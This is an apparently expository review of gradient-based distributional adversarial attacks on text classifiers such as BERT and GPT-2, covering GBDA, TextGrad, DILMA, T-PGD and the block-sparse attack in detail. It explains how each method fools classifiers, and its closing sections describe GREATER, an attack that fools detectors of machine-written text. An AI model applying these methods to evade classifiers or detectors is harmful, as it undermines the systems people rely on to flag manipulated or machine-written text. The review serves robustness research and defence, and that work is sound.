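Because GBDA draws up to 100 texts and returns the first that fools the victim, a high success rate doesn't mean that Θ produces mostly adversarial texts. If only 5% of draws fooled the victim, the chance that at least one of 100 would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. GBDA also doesn't use its remaining draws to find a better text, whereas TextFooler picks the successful swap closest in meaning.

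### Moving every word at once

A greedy attack changes one word at a time and never revisits its choices. In the first version of their paper, from April 2021, Guo and colleagues objected that attacks based on masked words make their changes in an arbitrary order. GBDA updates all the rows of Θ in every iteration, so the best choice for one word can change as its neighbours change.

This should help with pairs of swaps that only work together, but it doesn't guarantee finding them. In the review with the "sharp and witty script", "keen" and "droll" fool the victim together, but either one alone makes it slightly surer of "positive". If p is the probability of drawing "keen" and q the probability of drawing "droll", the expected probability of "positive" is

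0.90 + 0.02p + 0.01q − 0.58pq.

Raising p helps the attacker only when q is above 0.02/0.58, or 3.4%, and raising q helps only when p is above 1.7%. If both are at 10%, the gradient increases both, and the attack moves towards making both swaps. But with C = 12, GBDA starts each replacement at a probability of about one in 193,000. There, the gradient of this expression lowers both p and q, for the same reason that the greedy attack rejects both swaps.

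In practice, the attack may still escape, because many words resemble "keen" and "droll", the mixtures let their effects add up, and the noise sometimes gives an unlikely token a large weight. Zang and colleagues gave different searches the same substitutes, but Guo and colleagues compare whole attacks that differ in their candidates, constraints and access, so their results cannot show how much moving all the words together helps.

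Drawing tokens independently causes another problem. Suppose that both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would suit the attacker. If the first row is split evenly between "New" and "Los", and the second between "York" and "Angeles", half of all draws are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Θ cannot represent the link between "Los" and "Angeles", so the attack can avoid the bad combinations only by settling on one city. The same applies to words that the vocabulary splits into fragments. The first version of the GBDA paper claims an advantage over BERT-Attack here, because GBDA works on tokens and uses the language model to assess how well they fit together, so it never has to score combinations of fragments. The language model can penalise bad combinations during the optimisation, but it is not used in the final draw.

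### Gradients instead of trials

Each text TextFooler submits to the victim model reveals the effect of one swap, whereas one backward pass through the model estimates the effect of all 1.3 million possible swaps in a 43-token text, including swaps to words that no synonym list would contain. This works because, by the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of token j at position i is the dot product of token j's embedding and the gradient with respect to the mixed embedding at position i.

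These estimates are for a small shift in the mixture, but replacing a word completely is a large one, so the attack needs many iterations to keep correcting them. With 100 iterations of 10 samples, the victim model processes 1,000 mixed texts per attack, close to the 1,134 queries that TextFooler averages on an IMDB review, and each mixed text also requires a backward pass. The attack gets more information from each pass, but it does not reduce the number of passes. Hou and colleagues, who regard GBDA as the closest relative of their own gradient attack, list heavy computation as its weakness.

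### Constraints as part of the objective

GBDA's constraints are soft, so it can trade them off against each other continuously, and an attacker can add any constraint that has a gradient.

As evidence that the fluency penalty works, Guo and colleagues compare examples from attacks on GPT-2 on AG News with and without the penalty, keeping everything else fixed. One item reports that the European Commission is about to approve accession talks with Turkey, and GPT-2 correctly labels it world news. With the penalty, "The European Commission" becomes "The eurozone Union" and the talks are with Barcelona. Without it, Turkey is a step closer to "Uber", the Commission becomes the "Thecom Commission" and "accession" becomes "accessrage". GPT-2 labels both versions business news, with 100% confidence for the version with the penalty and 77% for the one without.

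The 2021 preprint has a second example, omitted from the published version, about a report predicting that the number of personal computers in the world will double. With the penalty, the attack changes "Market" to "Index" and "personal computers" to "personal consumers". Without the penalty, it produces the phrase "pensions expected to doublearound about 1.3 billion audits investors".

The penalty prevents broken words in these two texts. Guo and colleagues give no perplexity scores or reader ratings for the two conditions, so the size of the effect on a whole dataset is unknown. The examples also show that fluent wording can still change a text's meaning or make no sense. "Personal consumers" reads better than "doublearound", but it moves the item towards business, which is the label the victim model then gives. The reference to talks with Barcelona is grammatical but makes no sense.

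The similarity penalty is meant to prevent such changes but doesn't always succeed. In one of the paper's MNLI examples, "There is no assigned value" becomes "There is varying assigned value", which nearly reverses the statement. Guo and colleagues present this example as a success for the penalties because the replacement keeps the part of speech even though no rule requires it. In another example, "There isn't a fair representation" becomes "There isn also a fair representation", which breaks the grammar and obscures the negation.

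Some useful constraints have no gradient, such as BERT-Attack's filter for antonyms and TextFooler's check on parts of speech. Guo and colleagues mention that GBDA could apply such constraints by discarding sampled texts that violate them, but they did not do this and kept any sample that fooled the victim model.

### Many texts from one run

Once Θ is fixed, drawing more samples takes almost no computation. GBDA's transfer attack relies on this. It optimises Θ on GPT-2, then submits up to 1,000 samples to the new target model, stopping when the predicted label changes.

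The samples are only useful if they differ, but the objective doesn't reward variety. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) explains why in a study of images. The average damage over a set of altered inputs can't exceed the damage done by the worst one, so the best possible distribution puts all its probability on a single input. Optimising for average damage alone pushes towards that distribution. To prevent this, Dong and colleagues add a term that rewards entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread.

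The argument carries over to text, since the average loss over a set of texts cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. GBDA has no entropy term, and Facebook's code prints the entropy of Θ but leaves it out of the loss. Some variety evidently survives, because in the transfer tests the target's accuracy keeps falling as the attacker draws more samples, which could not happen if every draw were the same. This is plausibly because the run ends after 100 iterations, and because the margin loss stops pushing towards any particular text once it reaches zero.

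By the same inequality, a perfect search over single texts would do at least as well as any distribution, so a distribution can make the attack stronger only by making good texts easier to find. Dong and colleagues' experiments fit this. Over 100 test images, their learned distributions fooled the model about as well as a standard gradient attack with random restarts, but produced samples that were further apart, with an average distance of 1.95 compared with 1.56.

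### The gap between mixtures and real text

GBDA optimises its loss on mixtures of word embeddings, but the final attack must use actual words. Suppose a victim model correctly classifies a review containing either "fine" or "decent", but misclassifies it when given an embedding halfway between the two. The optimiser can reach a low loss by weighting the two words equally, yet every text the attacker then draws will fail. The language model used to measure fluency and similarity has the same weakness, because it was also trained on real tokens. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some draws may not be adversarial even after successful optimisation, so they draw up to 100.

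The error comes from the loss used to optimise Θ, not from drawing the final texts. Maddison and colleagues prove that taking the largest entry of a Gumbel-softmax sample selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, at any temperature, so the texts are exact samples from the distribution Θ defines.

A lower temperature would bring the mixtures closer to words. Maddison and colleagues show that with n options, samples never concentrate around a point between the options at temperatures up to 1/(n − 1). For BERT's vocabulary that limit would be 1/30,521, far too low for steady gradients. But they also found the limit stricter than necessary. The best temperature was 1 with four options and 2/3 with eight, and they expect larger sets to tolerate temperatures well above the limit. GBDA's temperature of 1 fits this advice, but its vocabulary is thousands of times larger than the sets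 they tried.

Another remedy is the "straight-through" method, in which the victim model receives the rounded token but the gradient is calculated as if it had received the mixture. The gradient therefore no longer matches the input that produced the loss. *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (2025) describes how to use the method in PyTorch with one setting, `hard=True`. Facebook's code uses it only for the final draws. Jang and colleagues compared the two versions on a model of handwritten digits with ten-way choices, and the straight-through version ended with a loss of 107.8, against 101.5 for the ordinary one. This result only weakly supports GBDA's choice, because the task did not involve attacks.

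### Earlier attacks on images and text

The idea of searching for a distribution came from work on images. In *NATTACK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) looked for a bell-shaped distribution around an image from which most samples would fool a classifier. In each of up to 600 rounds, they drew 300 noisy samples around the distribution's centre, measured the loss of each and moved the centre towards those that did best. The method needs no gradients from the classifier. They argued that averaging over many samples smooths out a loss surface that is too jagged for reliable gradient estimates. NATTACK matched or beat the best existing attacks against 13 defended classifiers and two undefended ones.

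NATTACK has two advantages that GBDA lacks. It can describe its distribution with fewer numbers than the image has pixels, while GBDA needs 30,522 numbers for every token. It also has no relaxation gap, because a point between two images is still an image.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already used Gumbel noise for text in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, which compares it with a greedy search. Both methods first choose which words to change, then choose replacements from the 500 most frequent words. The greedy attack tests the options on the victim model, which takes 326 + 5 × 500 = 2,826 queries for a 326-word review with five changes. The Gumbel attack trains a network in advance to output probabilities for both choices, then attacks new texts without searching. Yang and colleagues rated the greedy attack highest for success and the Gumbel attack medium, but they rated the Gumbel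 attack much more efficient.

In that direct comparison between the two families, the word-by-word search was stronger. This result has limited bearing on GBDA, because a network trained on many texts has to generalise to new ones, whereas GBDA optimises a new distribution for each text. The attacked models were also convolutional and recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in this literature.

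### Adjusting a language model instead of a matrix

*A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021) introduced another distributional attack, DILMA, in the same year as GBDA. DILMA gets the probabilities for each position from a masked language model that reads the original text, rather than from a free-standing matrix. The substitutes therefore start as words that suit the context, whereas GBDA's start as random tokens. The attacker then adjusts the last layers of the language model for each text.

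Each iteration has five steps:

1. The language model reads the text and outputs scores for every position.
2. The attacker samples an altered text from these scores with the straight-through method.
3. A substitute classifier estimates the probability C of the correct label, and a second network estimates how many words have changed.
4. The attacker calculates the loss, β(1 − D)² − log(1 − C), where D is the estimated number of changes. The first term is lowest when exactly one word has changed.
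5. The gradient of the loss updates the last layers of the language model.

The attack needs gradients, but neither the victim model nor a count of changed words provides them, so a neural network replaces each one. The victim was RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and its substitute was a small recurrent network trained on half of the data. The network that estimates the number of changed words was trained on about two million pairs of texts.

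Fursov and colleagues compared DILMA with four older attacks, including PWWS, a greedy attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. They also tested sampling from the language model without any optimisation. The figures are the victim's accuracy in per cent:

| Attack | AG News headlines | Requests to an assistant | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 89 | 94 | 89 |
| PWWS | 93 | 74 | 78 | 79 |
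| Sampling only | 89 | 64 | 72 | 82 |
| DILMA, no limit on changes | 82 | 57 | 57 | 77 |
| DILMA, with the penalty on changes | 86 | 58 | 53 | 76 |

DILMA lowered accuracy more than PWWS on all four tasks. A good part of the effect came from the language model alone, since sampling without optimisation also beat PWWS on three of them. (The paper is inconsistent about the baseline, and elsewhere gives the victim's accuracy on SST-2 as 82%.)

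The examples suggest that some of these successes are invalid. DILMA turned "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which most readers would call a positive review. It also changed "a rehash of every gangster movie" to "a rehash of every good film". Fursov and colleagues also report a score that divides each success by the number of words changed. DILMA scored highest on the first three tasks, but on Rotten Tomatoes it scored at most 0.052, compared with 0.102 for PWWS.

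Crowd workers then labelled 200 sentences from SST-2 after each of five attacks, with five workers per sentence. The majority answer matched the original label about 70% of the time for every attack, including 70% for DILMA and 72% for HotFlip, which had barely affected the victim model. Random guessing would match half the time. The paper gives no matching figure for unaltered sentences, so it's unclear how much of the disagreement came from the attacks and how much from the workers. The results give no evidence that DILMA preserved labels better than the word-replacement attacks.

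DILMA also samples each position independently once the language model has produced its scores. These scores depend on each word's original context but not on the other replacements in the same draw, so two substitutes that each suit the original sentence can still clash in the new one.

### Later uses of the idea

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reuses GBDA's mixed embeddings but drops the Gumbel noise, because it uses the embeddings to measure how sensitive a model is to small changes and does not sample altered texts.

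*RL-ATTACK* also uses sampling but does not use the victim's gradients. It adds a softmax layer to a pretrained language encoder to produce a distribution over the whole vocabulary for each position in a text, and trains that layer by reinforcement learning. The reward is the drop in the victim's confidence in the correct label. One variant gives a larger reward for the same drop when the victim was confident to begin with, so that training concentrates on the hardest cases. As in Yang and colleagues' Gumbel attack, the layer applies what it learned from earlier texts to new ones, whereas GBDA starts again from C for each text.

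## The case for gradient search without a distribution over the whole vocabulary

GBDA combines gradients with a probability for every token in the vocabulary, but an attack can use gradients without such a large distribution. TextGrad, by Hou and colleagues, optimises probabilities over a short candidate list. The block-sparse attack from *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) moves the embeddings of a single text and uses no distribution. T-PGD, from *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), also moves embeddings, but uses a language model to turn them back into words.

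Sadrizadeh and colleagues call GBDA's formulation "highly over-parameterized", and Hou and colleagues object to its computation and memory costs. The table counts the numbers each attack adjusts for a 43-token news item:

| Attack | Numbers per token | Total for 43 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 30,522 scores | 1,312,446 |
| TextGrad, 50 candidates per position | 51 probabilities | 2,193 |
| Block-sparse attack and T-PGD | 768 embedding coordinates | 33,024 |

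With m candidates per position, TextGrad's total is 43 × (m + 1). The table uses m = 50, the length of the candidate list Hou and colleagues used for most of the competing attacks. The last row assumes embeddings of 768 numbers, as in the standard BERT and the smallest GPT-2.

Many of GBDA's parameters are redundant in their effect on the victim model. At each position, the victim receives one mixed embedding of 768 numbers, so many different mixtures of the 30,522 tokens have exactly the same effect on it. The fluency penalty can still differ between these mixtures, because it depends on each token's weight.

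Memory is the weaker objection to a distribution over the whole vocabulary, since Θ takes up about 5 megabytes at four bytes per number, while BERT takes up more than 400. The stronger objection is that few of the 30,522 tokens suit any given position, and GBDA has to find them by gradient descent. If the attack instead draws from a list of 50 equally likely candidates, each has a one in 50 chance whenever the attack changes that position. In GBDA, each replacement token starts with a probability of about one in 193,000 when C = 12. The shorter list gives the attack a better chance of drawing "keen" and "droll" together and finding that the pair works.

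### TextGrad: a distribution over a short list

Like BERT-Attack, TextGrad takes a masked language model's m most probable tokens at each position as candidates. It then removes antonyms, function words and word fragments, and allows changes only to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These rules are not differentiable, but TextGrad can enforce them by applying them to the candidate list before optimisation starts.

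The attack then optimises zᵢ, the probability of changing position i, and uᵢⱼ, the probability of choosing candidate j if that position changes. If z is 0.4 for the word "worry" and u is 0.7 for its candidate "hell", a draw keeps "worry" 60% of the time, uses "hell" 28% of the time and picks another candidate 12% of the time.

TextGrad is therefore still a distributional attack. At position i, it keeps the original token with probability 1 − zᵢ and uses candidate j with probability zᵢuᵢⱼ, and these probabilities add up to one. Like GBDA, it samples each position independently, but it chooses from m + 1 options (the original token and m candidates) instead of the whole vocabulary of 30,522 tokens.

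An attack runs for 20 steps, each with four parts:

1. Draw 20 altered texts from the current probabilities.
2. Run the victim on each text and compute the margin loss and a fluency penalty.
3. Average the gradients over the 20 texts and move z and u a short way in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project z and u back onto the constraints.

Unlike GBDA, TextGrad computes the loss on real texts. It gets gradients by treating the altered embedding at position i as

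(1 − zᵢ) e(xᵢ) + zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ e(sᵢⱼ),

where xᵢ is the original token and sᵢⱼ is its jth candidate. As in GBDA, one backward pass then estimates the effect of every candidate, but only at positions that the draw changed. In a draw that leaves position i alone, zᵢ is 0 and the margin loss gives no information about that position's candidates, which is one reason to average over several draws.

The zᵢ must add up to no more than k, the limit on changes, and the uᵢⱼ for each position must add up to one. To enforce the first constraint, the projection subtracts the same amount from every zᵢ and sets any negative result to zero. If k is 1 and a step produces (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), subtracting 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). An option can therefore reach a probability of exactly zero, which GBDA's softmax never allows. The projection limits only the expected number of changes, so a single draw can still exceed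 k.

The fluency penalty is

Σᵢ zᵢ Σⱼ uᵢⱼ [ℓ(sᵢⱼ) − ℓ(xᵢ)],

where ℓ is the masked language model's loss for a token at that position. It scores each swap separately, so substitutes can still clash, as in DILMA.

After the last step, TextGrad draws another 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If all 20 fail, it starts again from different probabilities, up to ten times. This selection probably accounts for some of TextGrad's good perplexity scores, since Hou and colleagues also measure perplexity with a version of GPT-2.

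Hou and colleagues tested the method on BERT with parts of it removed. Removing the restarts lowered the success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the task. Removing the random sampling as well lowered it by a further 6 to 15 points. On AG News, this second step reduced it from 68.9% to 54.2%. Computing gradients on sampled texts therefore seems to matter a good deal, which supports the worry about the gap between GBDA's mixtures and real words. However, the experiment doesn't test GBDA directly, since GBDA adds noise to its mixtures.

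The gradients also seem to help beyond supplying good candidates. A greedy search that generated candidates the same way had a lower success rate than TextGrad on all five tasks, although only TextGrad could restart.

TextGrad's main drawback is that it cannot use a word that the masked language model ranks too low, however much that word would damage the victim model's prediction. Like GBDA, it only replaces tokens, and Hou and colleagues list insertions and deletions as future work. Choosing from a list of plausible words also doesn't guarantee that the text keeps its meaning. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) reran both attacks on BERT. On AG News, TextGrad succeeded about twice as often as GBDA, but its texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.77, compared with 0.93 for GBDA.

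A faster attack is also more practical for adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks throughout training and teach the model to resist them. When Hou and colleagues trained BERT this way with a five-step version of TextGrad, its accuracy on SST-2 under the full attack rose from 6.0% to 50.6%, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 93.1% to 80.4%. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found a similar loss, and the trained model was no better at resisting attacks that changed single characters.

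### The block-sparse attack: moving one text

Sadrizadeh and colleagues start with the embeddings of the original text and add a shift rᵢ to each one. They minimise

−(cross-entropy loss of the victim) + α Σᵢ ‖rᵢ‖,

where ‖rᵢ‖ is the length of the shift. The first term rewards wrong answers. The second stands in for the number of changed tokens, which has no useful gradient.

The penalty uses the length of each shift rather than its square to favour large changes to a few tokens over small changes to many. It pulls each shift towards zero with strength α however short the shift is, so an embedding moves away from its original position only where the victim model's gradient is stronger than α. With a squared penalty, the pull would fade near zero and many tokens could keep small shifts. The result is called "block-sparse" because most tokens' blocks of coordinates have no shift.

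After each gradient step, the attack rounds every embedding to that of the real token with the highest cosine similarity. (The printed formula selects the lowest similarity, but the accompanying text makes clear that the attack uses the highest.) Since a short step usually rounds back to the original token, the attack records every text it has produced. If the rounded text is new, the next step starts from it. If not, the attack continues from the unrounded embeddings, so that small steps can add up until rounding gives a different token.

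α starts at 10 divided by the number of tokens, which keeps the number of changes small. If the attack cannot fool the victim, it lowers α in stages to 2 divided by the number of tokens, which allows more changes. In tests on GPT-2, the attack cut accuracy to below 5% on AG News, MNLI and Yelp.

The attack follows a single path, so it produces only one adversarial text per run, while GBDA's transfer attack relies on many. It also has no language model to assess fluency, so it uses the victim model's embeddings to find reasonable substitutes.

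In one of the paper's examples, the attack changes "Linux" to "PC" in a news item, and the victim model's classification changes from science and technology to business. In another, the attack changes a rating of "0 for food quality" to "1" in a negative restaurant review, and the model classifies the review as positive. Both edits read well and probably leave the correct label unchanged.

A third example is more doubtful. The premise says that a venue stages rock concerts in the summer, and the attack changes "most" to "many" in the claim that most rock concerts take place there. The victim model now predicts that the premise implies the claim. Some readers would agree, in which case the attack has changed the correct answer instead of causing an error.

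*Confidence Elicitation* (2025), a paper on attacks that need no gradients, argues that projecting continuous vectors onto tokens, as this family does, tends to raise perplexity and lose meaning. *TransFool* (2023), an attack on translation systems, tries to reduce the problem by choosing the nearest token in a language model's embedding space, where distance better reflects word similarity.

### T-PGD: letting a language model choose the words

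T-PGD replaces this nearest-token rule with a decoder, BERT's masked-language-model head. BERT uses this layer to predict hidden words, and the layer can still convert BERT's internal vectors into words after BERT has learned another task. Yuan and colleagues change the embeddings slightly, pass them through several layers of BERT, and use the head to read out a new text, so the word changes can depend on context.

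The gradients come from a BERT model that the attacker has trained, which stands in for the victim. The victim itself only has to return a label. Yuan and colleagues first posted the method in October 2021, six months after the first version of GBDA. It works as follows:

1. Mask one random word in the text and add a little random noise to the embeddings.
2. Run the result through the first layers of the attacker's BERT and decode it into a text.
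3. Submit the text to the victim if it is new and closer in meaning to the original than any earlier attempt.
4. Stop if the victim is wrong, the similarity is above a threshold and the text contains no antonyms of the original words.
5. Otherwise, use the gradient from the attacker's model to adjust the noise, and decode again.

Each step continues from the altered embeddings, not from the decoded words, so small changes can accumulate here too. If the total change becomes too large, the attack starts again with new noise. (Taken literally, the rule in step 3 would prevent all further queries once the decoder reproduced the original text, so the working version presumably excludes that case.)

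The loss also includes a reconstruction term, which rewards changes that let the decoder recover the original text. Without this term, T-PGD fooled BERT on all SST-2 texts instead of 97.0% of them, but average similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79 and the average increase in perplexity grew from 344 to 876.

Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD against four victim models on SST-2, MNLI and AG News. Its success rate was between 93.6% and 99.3%, at least slightly higher in every case than those of TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and swarm search, all of which had access to the victim's probabilities. T-PGD also worked when the attacker's model had different training data, fooling BERT on 93.3% of SST-2 texts with a model trained on IMDB reviews and on 96.4% with one trained on Amazon reviews.

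In one of their tests, replacing the gradient-based changes with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the success rate on SST-2 from 93.6–97.3% to 47.5–56.6%. Because the candidates and the decoder stayed the same, this is the clearest evidence that the gradient makes the attack much more effective. Even with random changes, though, repeatedly altering and decoding a text fooled these models about half the time.

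Under the same label-only conditions, GBDA succeeded on 54% to 58% of SST-2 texts, barely better than T-PGD with random noise. These rates understate what GBDA can do with direct access to the victim's gradients. GBDA's texts were much less similar to the originals than T-PGD's, but their perplexity rose less in 10 of the 12 combinations of victim and task.

Many of the examples counted in T-PGD's high success rate are invalid. Three people labelled 100 original SST-2 sentences, 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. Their labels matched the original ones for 92% of the unaltered sentences, 68% of the T-PGD sentences and 48% of the BERT-Attack sentences. On a five-point scale for grammar and fluency, T-PGD's sentences scored 3.52 and BERT-Attack's 3.41, compared with 4.63 for the originals.

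T-PGD doesn't directly control which words change, because its decoder predicts a token for every position. It can therefore make changes that don't help fool the victim. It also needs more queries than BERT-Attack, 211 compared with 67 when attacking XLNet on SST-2. Although its gradients come from the attacker's own model, the attack depends on feedback from the victim. When Yuan and colleagues tested texts prepared against BERT on RoBERTa without adapting them, 45.3% succeeded.

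### What later work has kept

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), who built the *TROPT* toolbox for optimising text inputs, group GBDA with attacks that move embeddings and project them back to tokens. Newer attacks tend to combine parts of these designs with other kinds of search.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, an attack on detectors of machine-written text that is similar in design to T-PGD but ends with a greedy search. A small network, trained to predict the size of the gradient at each token, selects the most important tokens. The attack changes only those tokens' embeddings, with a single gradient step on a model the attacker controls, and a masked-language-model head proposes replacements. The attack then swaps in the replacements one at a time until the detector is wrong, and undoes every unnecessary swap.

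GREATER fooled its target on 96.6% of texts with an average of 63 queries, changing 7.3% of the text. In the same test, T-PGD succeeded on 49.9% and changed 38.0% of the text. Part of the gap may arise because T-PGD decodes every token, which creates more chances for unwanted changes in a long text. The comparison comes from the paper that introduced GREATER, but it shows that T-PGD's results on short texts may not carry over to other tasks.

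Other attacks use the gradient only to decide which words to change. One of these, A2T-MLM, succeeded more often than all four word-replacement attacks in the *WADBERT* tests. But in experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the related attack A2T succeeded on only 45.5% of texts, compared with 72.3% for TextFooler, which uses no gradients. Using gradients is therefore not enough to make an attack strong, because the result also depends on the candidate replacements and constraints.

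*SPARTA* (Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It keeps a distribution, but over sentence vectors instead of the vocabulary, and doesn't use the victim model's gradients. Its autoencoder compresses a whole sentence into one vector and can turn the vector back into a sentence. The attack places a bell-shaped distribution around the original sentence's vector, samples from it and decodes each sample. Reinforcement learning then moves the distribution towards samples that do more damage, while a penalty keeps its centre near the starting point.

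The autoencoder's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a mean and a spread for each number give 2,048 parameters, regardless of sentence length. That is close to TextGrad's total for a 43-token text with 50 candidates per position, but SPARTA can reword the whole sentence and change its length. However, the attacker can no longer limit the edit to particular words, and has to decode every sample and run the victim model on it to learn whether it helped.

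## Does optimising a distribution fool models more often?

On every task in the experiments that introduced it, GBDA fooled BERT more often than three word-replacement attacks did. Later experiments by other groups gave mixed results, and which attack did better often depended on how much each could change the text and how developers had trained the victim model. Nearly all the victims were versions of BERT or GPT-2, so the figures are out of date as measures of how vulnerable language models are, but they are still useful for comparing the search methods.

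### The original comparison

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT in two ways. In the white-box test, GBDA optimised Θ on BERT itself and drew up to 100 texts. In the transfer test, it optimised Θ on GPT-2 and submitted up to 1,000 draws to BERT, which returned only labels. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, from the paper's EMNLP 2021 version. Each MNLI example has a premise and a hypothesis, which the premise may imply.

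| Task | No attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, transfer | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1 | 3.5 | 8.8 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.0 |
| Yelp | 97.3 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | 93.0 | 1.8 | 8.5 | 11.4 | 13.6 | 24.0 |
| MNLI, hypothesis altered | 84.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 7.9 | 9.6 | 25.4 |
| MNLI, premise altered | 84.6 | 11.3 | 10.8 | 11.9 | 25.3 | 36.2 |

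Both versions of GBDA beat every other attack in every row, but some of the leads are small. On AG News, BERT still classified 88 in 1,000 texts correctly after GBDA's transfer attack, and 106 after BERT-Attack. If the two attacks were equally strong and each were tested on its own random sample of 1,000 texts, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six.

The white-box figures also changed between versions of the paper. In the April 2021 preprint, GBDA left BERT with 2.5% accuracy on AG News, 4.7% on Yelp and 3.0% on IMDB. The largest change, on a second set of MNLI sentences, was three points, more than GBDA's lead over BERT-Attack in several rows. The transfer figures for BERT stayed the same.

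On Yelp and MNLI, GBDA attacked BERT more successfully with texts optimised on GPT-2 than with texts optimised using BERT's own gradients. This is surprising, because the victim's gradients should be more useful. However, the transfer attack was allowed ten times as many samples, and its texts on these tasks were less similar to the originals, so it probably changed them more aggressively. Part of GBDA's measured strength therefore comes from how many samples it is allowed and how much it can change the text.

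The word-replacement results may not come from the same experiment as the distributional results. Guo and colleagues write that they ran the older attacks on BERT models from the TextAttack library. But several of their figures, including TextFooler's 13.6% on IMDB and the query counts for both TextFooler and BERT-Attack, are identical to those Li, Ma and colleagues published with BERT-Attack in 2020. If Guo and colleagues copied them, the attacks were tested on different copies of BERT and probably on different texts.

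The transfer attack also relied on a GPT-2 model trained on the same data as the victim. When GPT-2 was trained on IMDB instead of Yelp, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 26.1%, about five times its accuracy under BERT-Attack. When GPT-2 was trained on Yelp and the attack targeted BERT on IMDB, GBDA reduced accuracy to 11.1%, about the same as BERT-Attack did.

### Reruns by other groups

Hou and colleagues reran GBDA on BERT as a baseline for their own attack, TextGrad. They also tested BBA, a 2022 attack that searches TextFooler's substitutes by Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Their tasks include RTE, a small dataset similar to MNLI, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question. The figures are success rates in per cent:

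| Task | GBDA | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE | BBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 85.7 | 82.8 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| MNLI | 93.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 82.9 |
| RTE | 68.2 | 59.6 | 64.6 | 65.7 | 60.7 |
| QNLI | 63.5 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 62.3 | 60.3 |
| AG News | 70.3 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 74.7 |

GBDA beat TextFooler on all five tasks but had the highest success rate only on MNLI and RTE. Its clearest win was on MNLI, where it led BERT-Attack by 4.6 points. The other attacks' rates on RTE are consistent with a sample of 178 texts, so GBDA's 2.5-point lead there would be only four or five texts. On SST-2 it came fourth of the five attacks, though less than a point behind BAE.

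Hou and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason than GBDA's inventors to get the best results from it. But they did use its published settings, including 100 iterations and a similarity weight within the recommended range.

According to their appendix, every other attack could change at most 25% of a text's words, while GBDA had only its soft penalties and no fixed limit. This should help GBDA. However, they set its similarity weight to 50 for SST-2 and MNLI and to 200, the top of the recommended range, for the other three tasks, because smaller weights had produced very poor texts there. A weight of 200 restricts the attack, so the net effect could favour either GBDA or the other attacks.

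Success rates in these tests depend heavily on how many words an attack may change. On SST-2, raising the limit from 25% to 30% of words increased BERT-Attack's success rate from 86.4% to 92.0%, and raising it from 20% to 25% increased TextFooler's from 75.4% to 82.8%. These gains are larger than any gap between GBDA and the other attacks on that task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that its genetic attack reduced a convolutional network's accuracy to 5.8%, compared with 27.6% for BAE, but the genetic attack changed 21.4% of the words and BAE changed 12.9%. Without a common limit, the lower accuracy could be due to a better search or to changing more words.

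Two other groups, neither promoting an attack of its own, used GBDA to test defences. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, found that GBDA beat TextFooler on an ordinary BERT, slightly on SST-2 and Yelp and clearly on AG News. Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, found that GBDA cut an ordinary BERT's accuracy to 0.4% on both IMDB and AG News. On QNLI it was much weaker than the word-replacement attacks, leaving 16.3% accuracy compared with 5.3% for TextFooler and 3.5% for BERT-Attack. Yang, Liu and He took the word-replacement figures for the ordinary BERT from an earlier paper, so the attacks may again have been run on different copies of the model.

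AG News is the one task that all four groups used. This table converts their results for an ordinary BERT to success rates in per cent:

| Experiment | GBDA, white-box | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, 2021 | 96.3 | 86.8 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Hou and colleagues, 2022 | 70.3 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 68.0 |
| Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022 | 98.6 | 88.3 | – | 74.8 |
| Yang, Liu and He, 2024 | 99.6 | 78.4 | 93.2 | – |

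GBDA leads in every row, so its advantage over these attacks on AG News looks real under the conditions researchers usually give it. But its success rate varies by almost 30 points on the same task and type of model. The similarity weight of 200 probably explains much of the low rate in the second row. The differences between rows are often larger than those between attacks, so it is unsafe to compare GBDA's rate from one paper with another attack's rate from a different paper.

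Some published comparisons repeat figures from earlier papers. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) ranks GBDA above BERT-Attack, BAE and TextFooler on four tasks, but its figures for AG News and Yelp are the same as those in the original GBDA paper. Such tables add little independent evidence, though they make the result look well replicated.

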